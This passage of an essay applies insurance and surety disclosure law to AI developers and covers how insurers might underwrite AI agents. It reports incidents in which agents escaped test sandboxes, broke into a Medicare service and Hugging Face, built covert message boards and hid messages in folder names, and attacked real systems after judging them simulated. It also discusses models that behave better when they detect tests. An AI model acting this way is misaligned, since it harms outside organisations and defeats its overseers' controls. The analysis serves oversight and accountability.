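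It makes sense for the surety to bear the risk that the developer lies, because the surety chose the developer as a customer, questioned it and charged for the risk. The state asked for a bond so that it would not have to depend on the developer's word, which it would still have to do if a lie by the developer could cancel the bond.

Now suppose the developer tells the same lie to a liability insurer. A model damages a hospital's records, the insurer discovers the earlier break-in, and it rescinds the policy. The hospital still has its $6 million judgment against the developer. A rich developer would pay the judgment itself, but if the developer is bankrupt, the hospital bears most of the loss, though it never saw the application form and could not have corrected it.

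Some compulsory insurance laws protect injured third parties even when the policyholder lied to the insurer. In Britain, a motor insurer that discovers after a crash that the driver lied on the application must generally still pay the injured person, and may try to recover the money from the driver. This puts the insurer in much the same position as a surety. A law that required AI developers to carry liability insurance to protect the public would need a similar provision, or people harmed by developers that lied to their insurers would have the least protection. A customer negotiating privately could ask for a policy in which the insurer gives up its right to rescind against injured third parties.

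An insurer that cannot rescind a policy has more to lose if the applicant lies, so it would charge more or investigate harder before selling one. The extra investigation of a frontier developer might be valuable in itself.

### Applying the rules to AI developers and deployers

No court appears to have applied these disclosure rules to a guarantee of an AI developer's conduct, so the following table applies them by analogy. The wording of an actual policy or bond could change any of the answers.

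| Arrangement | Who must speak | About what | When | Who loses if they stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer buys liability insurance | The developer | Material past incidents and test results; in Britain, also what a reasonable search would reveal | Before the policy starts and at each renewal; earlier if the policy requires it | The developer, and its victims if it cannot pay |
| Developer is bonded in favour of a regulator | The regulator; the developer must answer the surety's questions truthfully | Serious past breaches that the regulator knows of and the surety would not expect | Before the regulator accepts the bond, and probably before it relies on the bond for another model | The regulator and the people it protects, if the regulator was silent; the surety, if only the developer was |
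| Developer is bonded in favour of a customer | The customer; the developer must answer the surety's questions truthfully | Serious breaches the customer has seen, such as an agent entering forbidden systems | Before the customer accepts the bond, and on discovering a breach if it keeps using the models | The customer, if it was silent; the surety, if only the developer was |
| Deployer buys fidelity-type cover on an agent | The deployer | Known misconduct by the agent, and anything the application form asks about | Before cover starts and at renewal; cover for the agent may end as soon as the deployer learns of misconduct | The deployer, and strangers who depend on it to compensate them |

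The regulator is in the most awkward position because it may hold incident reports that the law forbids it to share. A court could then find that the regulator had no reasonable opportunity to tell the surety, but the surety would be guaranteeing the developer without having seen the reports of its worst failures. The simplest solution is for the developer to consent, when it applies for the bond, to the regulator sharing those reports with the surety.

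An obligee's duty to disclose also covers only what it knows. A regulator that inspected a developer, found a serious breach and didn't tell the surety could lose its bond, while one that never inspected would have nothing to disclose and would keep it. This gives a cautious official a slight incentive not to inspect. A bond could remove that incentive by requiring the regulator to inspect at set intervals and send its findings to the surety.

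If the bond is meant to compensate injured people, they could lose money because the regulator failed to disclose what it knew, even though they did nothing wrong. The bond could provide that the regulator's non-disclosure affects only the state's own recovery. A surety would probably charge more for this term, but without it the public's protection would depend on how well the regulator keeps track of its correspondence.

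With fidelity-type cover, the party that knows most about an agent's failures may have no duty to disclose them. The developer of the agent's underlying model may have seen it misbehave in dozens of tests, but the developer is not a party to the deployer's policy, and the deployer cannot disclose failures it has not been told about. Under the British Act, a reasonable search can extend to information held by others, so a British deployer may have to ask the developer before it buys cover. Elsewhere, the insurer could require the deployer to obtain the developer's written answers and attach them to the application.

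## What counts as a known failure of an AI system

A developer's written answers can't cover failures it hasn't noticed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers weeks or months earlier. The evidence was in records that nobody had read closely.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI had an experimental model research how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays the company's account. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model opened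 anyone's medical records.

The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

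Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he conceded that it should have spoken much sooner and agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

None of these accounts mentions an insurer or a surety, so the cover discussed below is hypothetical.

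### Whether an unread log is knowledge

Nobody seems to have noticed the breach until OpenAI's review, although the company's logs recorded it. In California, the duty to disclose covers only what the buyer knows, so a developer would probably not have to disclose what an unread log contains. In Britain, it might have to disclose the contents if a reasonable search would have found them, so the difficulty of the search matters.

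On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and by 24 July it had identified six in which a Claude model had entered an organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

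OpenAI's search is far larger, covering about 50 petabytes of data and costing more than US$500,000 a day, even with AI models helping to read the records. A careful buyer of insurance could reasonably do what Anthropic did in two days, but few insurers would expect a buyer to read every training record before buying an ordinary policy.

What is reasonable also changes with events. In June, an insurer might not have thought to ask whether a developer's models had attacked third parties during tests. By the end of July, OpenAI had disclosed such an attack, and Anthropic had published its own findings and urged other developers to run similar reviews. A developer that bought cover in August without checking for such attacks would have had trouble defending its ignorance.

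Automated monitoring makes a developer more likely to know about a failure recorded in its logs. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff for urgent review. If staff ignored such an alert, a court would probably treat it as information the company had, like a letter it received but didn't open.

In four of the runs that Anthropic found, Claude Opus 4.7's recorded reasoning eventually identified the target as a real system, but the attack continued. That hardly means Anthropic knew this, just as courts generally do not treat an employer as knowing what a cashier who steals from it knows. But the recorded reasoning is easy to search, so a reasonable search should probably include it.

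### Cover starting on 1 July

Suppose OpenAI had bought a year's liability insurance starting on 1 July. It had not found the Medicare breach, so it would probably have had nothing to disclose about it, but its staff had already seen related trouble.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access around 26 May, as well as an agent using an improvised message board that agents had built inside a service that supplied them with software packages. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the same service both as a message board and as a route into OpenAI's network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

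The report adds that in early July the significance of these messages was "not apparent to leaders" responsible for incident response. This matters in Britain, where a company is taken to know what its senior managers know. But a reasonable search would surely include asking the security team whether any agent had got around its restrictions, and on 1 July the truthful answer was yes. California's Civil Code generally treats a company as having notice of what its employees learn and ought to pass on, so the same observations might count as known there too.

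OpenAI would have had even less excuse for silence if the cover had started on 7 July. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service, and OpenAI took the affected copy offline. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

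The insurer might not have paid for the Medicare breach even if the application had been perfect. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, explains that a claims-made policy may exclude the policyholder's conduct before a "retroactive date". If that date had been 1 July, the policy would not have covered an event on 18 June.

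### Cover renewed on 1 September

By 1 September, OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least 20 days. The insurer could have learned of it only from OpenAI, because Australia's prime minister did not reveal it until late September. OpenAI would have had to disclose the breach to the insurer in Britain, and almost certainly in California. In states where the insurer has to ask, whether OpenAI had to disclose it would have depended on the questions in the application form.

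| Event | Disclosable on 1 July? | Disclosable on 1 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice forbidden internet access (about 26 May) | Probably | Public since 26 August |
| Medicare breach (18 June) | Probably not, because nobody had found it | Yes |
| Alert about agents probing OpenAI's network (27 June) | Probably | Public since 26 August |
| Hugging Face break-in (11–13 July) | It had not happened | Public since 16 July; OpenAI's part in it public since 21 July |

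Kwon's reason for waiting would not have justified telling an insurer nothing, because an insurer can allow for gaps in an incomplete account only if it receives one. The developer does need to be careful about how it describes unfinished work. On 10 September, OpenAI wrote in an email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By 28 September, according to IT-Online, the company was saying that the model had retrieved credentials. An insurer given only the first version would have underestimated the breach, even if OpenAI believed that version at the time.

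A developer that is still searching its records should tell the insurer which ones it has searched and that more findings may follow. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* quotes OpenAI as saying it was working back through its records "month by month". By then, it had notified more than 100 organisations.

Prompt disclosure can also protect the developer. Many claims-made policies let the policyholder report an incident that might lead to a claim, and cover the claim even if it arrives after the policy ends. If OpenAI's old policy had expired on 31 August, a report in August could have secured cover under it. A report on 10 September would have been too late, and the new insurer would probably have excluded the breach.

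### What outsiders knew

Suppose the Australian government was the obligee of a bond on OpenAI's conduct, and a department other than Services Australia accepted the bond on 12 September. OpenAI's email had arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Security staff began looking into it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

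The surety could argue that the government had known about the breach since 11 September and should have disclosed it, while the department could reply that it had known nothing. A bond could avoid this dispute by naming one office whose knowledge counts, if the government also agreed to send that office any reports its agencies received. Staff would also need to know which reports to send. Services Australia initially rated the breach as "low" in impact, so an official might not have thought it would matter to a surety.

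Outside evaluators know only what they are allowed to examine. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A guarantor that relied only on their analysis could have missed the warnings in May and June.

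Business partners may hold useful records too. Anthropic's three incidents began in a test environment run by the company Irregular, and Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have checked transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Under the British Act, a reasonable search by Anthropic might therefore have to include asking Irregular.

Deployers hold the records of what agents do in their businesses. A developer that has promised not to keep its customers' data could answer an insurer truthfully and still leave out most of its models' failures in everyday use.

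### Failures in tests and failures in service

The Medicare, Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents all happened during training or testing, when the models lacked some of the safeguards that public versions have. There have also been alleged failures after release. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, mentions chatbots accused of encouraging suicides and an agent that submitted fake tips about unsolved murders.

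If a policy covered only products in service, a developer might argue that it need not disclose failures in tests. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, and Anthropic says its public models' safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found. Both may be right, but a prudent insurer would want to judge the safeguards for itself. It would also want to know that the Hugging Face incident involved a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although a research prototype did most of the damage. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

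A near miss is harder to classify. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet could not open some linked files because it had no internet access. It tried and failed to get access through the software service. Few insurers would have changed a premium over one failed attempt, but the attempt left a file behind, and within days other agents were leaving notes for one another in the same service. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet.

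Materiality depends on what a prudent insurer would have thought when it sold the policy, so later events would not make the 8 May attempt disclosable by itself. Omitting the 26 May success would be much harder to justify, even if it harmed no outsider. An application form could ask for every case in which a model got past a control or entered an outside system, but only a count of failed attempts. This would spare the insurer from having to review too many trivial reports.

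Developers should avoid promising too much when they answer insurers' questions. Underwriters now ask for evaluation results and other records of how a company governs its AI, and Halbreich discusses how such answers can become warranties that an insurer uses to deny a claim. Before July, Anthropic might have written in good faith that its models had no internet access during these tests, since neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open. Stating what it had checked, and when, would have been safer.

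### Earlier models and their successors

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Under such a policy, a developer might be tempted to retire a model before the insurance renewal and leave that model's failures off the form.

Whether an old failure still matters depends on its cause. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests would have been there for any model, so retiring Claude Opus 4.7 would not have fixed it. An insurer would want to know about that failure because it concerns how Anthropic and its partner run tests.

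The models behaved differently in the three incidents. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after identifying the target as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early in its reasoning, it had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that the environment was simulated. A newer research model stopped after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic considers this pattern consistent with improvement, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. A developer can argue to its insurer that its models have improved, but only by disclosing the older failures.

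OpenAI's experience shows how a failure can carry over to a later system. OpenAI trained its July research agents while the first message board and the internet access were still available. After it blocked the old method of exchanging messages, those agents found a new one, which was to hide messages in folder names. A developer should therefore presume that it must disclose a predecessor's failure unless it has good evidence that the cause is gone.

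### Incident-reporting laws

California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it probably would not have qualified. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests. From 2027, the office will publish only an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, so an insurer would learn little from it about any one developer.

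New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which must protect confidential information. In all three places, the simplest way for a guarantor to see a report is to require a copy from the developer as a condition of cover.

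American securities rules require a listed company to publicly disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the rule mainly concerns attacks on the company's own systems and data, so it would fit a listed company in Hugging Face's position better than a developer whose model attacked someone else.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. The effect would depend heavily on when the reporting deadline starts. OpenAI sent its email at least 29 days after its security team documented the breach. A 72-hour or 15-day limit counted from then would have required an earlier report, while a 30-day limit might have changed nothing. A deadline that starts on discovery would not have covered the weeks before August, when nobody had looked.

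### The incentive not to know

A developer may be better off not searching its old logs for failures. Suppose that a search would cost $2 million and have a 30 per cent chance of revealing a serious breach (the figures are invented). Finding the breach would add $5 million to the developer's premiums and $10 million to its expected legal costs, but would also let it fix a fault that would otherwise cost it $12 million. On average, the search would cost the developer $6.5 million and save it $3.6 million, so the developer does not search.

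If the developer does investigate, it may have lawyers run the inquiry so that the findings are privileged, meaning that opponents in a lawsuit cannot demand them. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) found that lawyers running such inquiries after computer break-ins limit who may see the findings and often discourage technical investigators from recommending improvements, so the company learns less from the breach.

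Court decisions encourage this caution. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to give an investigator's report on a data breach to the people suing it. One reason was that the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. A lawyer who has read that decision may well advise against sending such a report to an insurer.

AI developers would face a further complication if they used AI models to read their logs. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that one defendant's conversations with an AI tool were not privileged. Under the judge's reasoning, such conversations could be privileged if a lawyer directed the tool, according to Haven Safety AI's *New 2026 Insurance Exclusions and First-of-Its-Kind Federal Ruling Raise the Stakes* (2026), a press release from a company that sells safety software. The release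 promotes a white paper that recommends keeping routine safety work as ordinary business records and having lawyers handle investigations of severe incidents, with restricted access. If AI developers followed this advice, their insurers would see more about minor incidents than about severe ones.

But privilege in the United States protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. OpenAI could have kept a lawyer's analysis of the Medicare breach from an insurer, but could not have used the lawyer's involvement as a reason to deny that the breach happened.

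In October 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, described a similar problem for company directors. He suggested that insurance could help enforce the voluntary White House accord. According to Hindustan Times, he said that an insurer could in some circumstances cite a safety issue reported internally under the accord to deny directors' and officers' cover, which protects executives from personal liability.

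For example, suppose a developer's safety team tells the board in March that an agent has escaped a test. In June, the directors renew their insurance and answer "no" to a question on the form about whether they know of anything that might lead to a claim. Investors sue in September, and the insurer finds the March report. The insurer would have a strong case for refusing to pay. Directors who disclosed the report would be in a better position, though they might have to pay more or accept an exclusion. But directors who had never received the report could truthfully answer "no", so the threat Sacks described also gives a board some reason to discourage staff from reporting bad news.

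Other rules have the opposite effect, including the British Act's rule on deliberate ignorance. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can be liable for failing to set up any system for learning of serious dangers. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety.

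The conduct of AI developers in 2026 is some evidence against the most cynical view. Anthropic searched for breaches, and the two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed them. But Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI reviewed its older records only after the Hugging Face break-in. It is hard to know whether either company would have searched without that publicity.

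### Safe harbours, shared data and public filings

A safe harbour protects a company that reports its own failures. In the example above, an insurer could promise not to raise the premium for any breach that the developer found itself and reported within 30 days. The search would then cost an expected $5 million, still more than the $3.6 million benefit. Legal costs are the larger obstacle, and lawmakers could not remove them entirely without taking compensation away from victims.

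Congress took a narrower approach in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Litigants cannot use a report made under the law as evidence, but they can still sue over the incident itself. This protection would help less with incidents like the Medicare breach, because a victim that had noticed nothing would learn from the developer's notice that it had a claim.

An insurer could instead make the search a condition of cover. With the promise about premiums, searching would leave the developer in the example with a net loss of $1.4 million, and the developer would search if the insurance was worth more than that to it. A developer willing to go uninsured could still refuse.

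Insurers could also learn from a shared pool of anonymised incidents. In American aviation, pilots and other staff send confidential safety reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and adds the reports to a public database. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Anonymity would be harder to preserve with only a handful of frontier developers, since a few details about the Medicare breach would identify OpenAI. A pool would show insurers how often models fail across the industry, but not which developer is the riskiest.

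Public filings do identify the company. The registration statement for Anthropic's share sale, which Bloomberg Law quotes, describes models "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given". Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a document, so the company has a strong reason to be accurate. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when the event has already happened. Alphabet had not disclosed a privacy bug in its Google+ social network, and later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

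The sentence Bloomberg Law quotes from the filing omits how many incidents occurred, which models were involved and whether anyone fixed the causes. A developer might still argue that its insurer already knew about the problem because the filing was public. An insurer should ask for a list of the incidents behind the sentence before agreeing to cover them.

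## How a guarantor checks what it is told

A list of past incidents contains only what the developer has found and is willing to admit. To learn more, a guarantor has to test the developer's systems, write terms that careless developers will avoid, and keep monitoring after cover begins. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, gives the fullest account of how an insurer might do this.

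Four of the report's 37 listed authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and publishes a standard that the report evaluates. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and Moody's, which models risk for insurers. Anthropic and OpenAI each employ one, and most of the rest are at universities, research institutes and policy groups. Only Trout, the lead author, necessarily endorses every claim. The report mainly concerns businesses that build or use agents that run on someone else's model. It predicts that insurers of frontier developers will need many of the same tools but will put more effort into preventing losses.

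### What happens at a single price

Suppose 100 companies run similar AI agents, and a serious accident would cost any of them $10 million. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented.) Half the companies are careful and have a 2 per cent chance of an accident each year, while the rest are careless and have a 6 per cent chance. A fair premium would be $200,000 for a careful company and $600,000 for a careless one.

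An insurer that can't tell careful companies from careless ones might charge everyone the average, $400,000. If a careful company would pay at most $300,000 for insurance, it goes without. Once the careful companies have left, the insurer's expected claims rise to $600,000 per customer, and it has to raise its price. This problem, called adverse selection, leaves the safer half of the market uninsured.

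Trout and colleagues think the danger is high for AI agents because two agents that look alike can have very different safeguards. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models and got very different results, even though the models were of similar ability and age.

### Questionnaires

The cheapest check is a questionnaire. Trout and colleagues would ask whether an AI agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how closely people oversee it. They expect some of the most useful answers to be about staff, such as who manages AI risk, what powers that person has, and whether that person can explain basic safeguards.

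One such safeguard is the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three abilities: handling untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important internal changes. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and customer records can't be tricked into leaking the records if it has no way to send or change anything.

Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and the answers describe a single moment in the year. A questionnaire for a frontier developer would also need to cover unreleased models.

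### AIUC-1 and its auditors

An audit can check some of the answers. AIUC launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls, with an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. The agent then faces thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make it misbehave.

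Certification can make an AI product eligible for insurance. ElevenLabs announced an insurance policy for its AI voice agents that depends on AIUC-1 certification, according to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*. The certification required more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

Other standards require less of the agent itself. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards treat hallucinations, or made-up output. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention them. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends ways to measure and reduce them, but it is voluntary. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI has a general control on invalid outputs. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards and requires the agent to pass an outside test. An AIUC employee led the team that made the comparison, although it also lists AIUC-1's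 drawbacks, including the burden on companies and requirements that keep changing.

Zeltser points out that the AIUC-1 standard does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate decides which of its systems to submit. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies that took money from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

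AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. How much they would hurt depends on its contracts. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC works with insurance partners. A firm that arranges cover with a partner's money usually earns a commission and may lose some of it when claims rise, but the partner pays the claims. AIUC also has ties to Anthropic, a frontier developer. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work there, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann is an investor in AIUC.

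A guarantor of a frontier developer could not rely on AIUC-1 alone, because the standard covers agents that businesses deploy and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. For example, a certificate for a developer's customer service agent would not cover how the developer contains an experimental model during training.

### Tests in place of loss records

Insurers usually set prices from past claims. Claims records for AI agents are scarce and soon out of date, so Trout and colleagues propose supplementing them with test results. Performance evaluations measure how often an agent fails at ordinary tasks. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent fail, indicates how bad a failure could be. Where several agents work together, testers can corrupt one agent's output to see whether the others catch the error.

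The results go into a formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a bank's AI agent handles 1 million refund requests a year. In tests it wrongly pays one request in 10,000, and the average mistake costs $500, so the expected loss is $50,000 a year. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, by 1.5 because the agent works in finance, and by 1.2 because a fault in the underlying model could hit many policyholders at once. That gives $72,000, and a 10 per cent profit margin brings the premium to $80,000.

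The discount for safeguards can be large. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineers' reports. Trout and colleagues consider the factor for simultaneous losses the most uncertain.

Tests are much less informative about rare failures. If an agent passes 5,000 randomly chosen tests without failing, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,700 uses. (The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.) At a million uses a year, there could still be about 600 failures. Testers can't count failures at all for a frontier developer's worst risks. They can measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but not how often someone will use it to make one.

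A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious software package after concluding that its surroundings were simulated, so a test might make such a model look worse than it is in real use. It costs a guarantor more when a test makes a model look better than it is. Suppose the refund agent detects 80 per cent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its true failure rate would be five times the measured one, and the $80,000 premium should have been $400,000. An insurer could look for this by comparing test results with logs of the agent's real work.

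Testers see only what the applicant shows them. Trout and colleagues propose meaningfully lower premiums for developers that give testers deeper access. The discount should help persuade a developer that merely finds testers a nuisance, but one with something serious to hide would gladly pay more to limit their access.

### Retentions and what they reveal

Contract terms can also lead buyers to reveal what they know. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, showed how an insurer can separate safe customers from risky ones by offering a choice of policies. The policies can differ in their retention, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. A careless company expects to pay its retention more often, so it has more reason to avoid a large one.

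Take the same 100 companies. The insurer now offers full cover for $600,000, or cover with a $7 million retention for $60,000. Each price equals the expected claims of the companies it is meant for, since 2 per cent of the remaining $3 million is $60,000. Each company adds up what a policy would cost it:

premium + p · R + k · p(1 − p) · R²

Here p is the company's chance of an accident and R is its retention in millions of dollars. The last term represents its dislike of uncertainty. Setting k at 0.051 makes a careful company willing to pay $300,000 for full cover, as before.

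| Choice | Cost to a careful company | Cost to a careless company |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $300,000 | $888,000 |
| Full cover for $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| $7 million retention for $60,000 | $249,000 | $621,000 |

The careful companies choose the retention and the careless ones choose full cover, even though the insurer has inspected none of them. If the retention were only $6 million and the premium were set the same way, the careless companies would choose it too. The careful companies therefore have to bear most of their own risk to prove they are careful.

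The arrangement can break down when careless companies are rare. If only five of the 100 were careless, an insurer could profitably offer everyone full cover for a little over $220,000, and the careful companies would switch to it. A rival could then attract the careful companies by offering a policy with a $1 million retention for $190,000, and the first insurer would lose money covering the careless ones that remained. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that such a market may have no stable set of policies.

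### Why this is hard with five developers

To design the menu, the insurer had to know the two accident rates, 2 and 6 per cent. It could not learn such rates from a handful of frontier developers. A developer with a 1 per cent annual chance of a disaster has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one for ten years, and a developer with a 3 per cent annual chance has a 74 per cent chance. Ten years without a disaster would barely distinguish them, and by then neither would be running the same models. Even if the prices were right on average, one disaster among five customers could ruin the insurer.

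A developer may also accept a large retention because it is rich enough to bear the loss, or because it is overconfident and does not expect one, rather than because it is safe. If a careless company in the example sincerely believed its risk was 2 per cent, it would choose the $7 million retention, and the insurer would collect $60,000 for cover with expected claims of $180,000.

Raising the retention above the value of the developer's assets adds nothing, because the developer can't pay the excess. The guarantor can ask for collateral to make sure it collects a smaller retention, and a surety can do the same to back the indemnity agreement. A developer that expects to keep its promise should mind posting collateral less than one that expects to break it, because it expects to lose only the temporary use of the money. Collateral is also limited to what the developer owns.

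With so few customers, a guarantor would probably learn more by studying each one closely than by watching which policy it picked.

### Warranties, exclusions and named models

A warranty is a term in which the policyholder promises that something is true or will stay true. If it isn't, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim. The rule of two would make a good warranty, because configuration records show which permissions an agent had. A promise to use "appropriate safeguards" would lead to the same disputes as a bond for "safe development".

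Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers of AI agents exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, since three suppliers account for over 80 per cent of the business market and one fault could produce thousands of claims. This exclusion is hard to apply without good logs, because nobody can otherwise tell whether a false answer came from the model or from the customer's setup. A policy with this exclusion would also be useless to a frontier developer, whose main risk is a fault in its own model.

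An insurer can also limit cover to a named model, so that it never pays for one it has not examined. A developer that releases a new model every few months would then need to amend its policy often. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers a yearly policy on the developer as a whole. The insurer would reassess after a significant change, such as a new frontier training run, the public release of a model's weights, or abilities beyond those it evaluated. Workers' compensation insurers similarly charge an estimated premium and correct it at the end of the year using the actual payroll.

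The developer would be the first to know that a model had exceeded its evaluated abilities, but it might delay reporting this to meet a launch date. A guarantor would do better to require notice at the start of every large training run. Notice after the weights are released comes too late, because the developer can't recall the copies.

### Monitoring during cover

Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, an insurer that tested an agent could a year later be covering one that handled tasks eight times as long.

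They expect monitoring to develop in two stages. At first, insurers would rely on frequent audits and tests, and policyholders would have time between audits to fix any problems. A policyholder that did not fix them could face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal. Later, cloud companies and model providers would send insurers data about their customers, such as which model a business uses, whether it has switched off the content filters, and how often its agents move money or run code. Insurers could then base premiums on how a business actually uses AI, as some motor insurers base them on how people drive.

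The second stage has a gap when the policyholder is itself a model provider. OpenAI could tell an insurer a great deal about a bank that uses its models, but OpenAI has no model provider of its own to report on it in the same way. A cloud company could report how much computing power a developer used, but it could say little about what the developer's staff saw in the results.

An embedded evaluator could fill much of that gap. This is an outside expert who works inside the developer for months, with access to its staff and unreleased models. Such a person might have seen the odd messages that OpenAI's agents were leaving for one another in May 2026, or at least heard staff discussing them. A visiting auditor working from a checklist probably would not have known to ask about them.

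An evaluator's usefulness to a guarantor depends on its terms of work. METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face break-in in depth, but only for the week that OpenAI asked about. A guarantor would want an evaluator who could choose what to examine and report serious problems without the developer's approval, though the developer would reasonably want to keep its technical secrets out of those reports. An insurance buyer need not disclose what the insurer already knows. If the insurer's evaluator sees a failed test, the developer could therefore argue that the insurer knew about it, so the policy should state whether the evaluator's knowledge counts as the insurer's.

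A guarantor that discovers a problem could have the right to refuse cover for any new model until the developer fixes the problem. The developer would feel the effect at its next launch, while people already exposed to its older models would stay protected. Suspending all cover would leave victims of models already in use without that protection, and a surety often can't withdraw from a bond at all.

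The evidence that monitoring reduces losses comes mainly from cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues compare insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums spent on claims. The gap between the best and worst 25% of large American cyber insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that the better insurers chose customers more carefully and helped them prevent losses. But they grouped the insurers by the same loss ratios they were comparing, so some of the gap must be luck.

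They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent over four years among insured companies, compared with 250 per cent across the economy. This result is more encouraging than Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance, although companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

### Forensic reports after a loss

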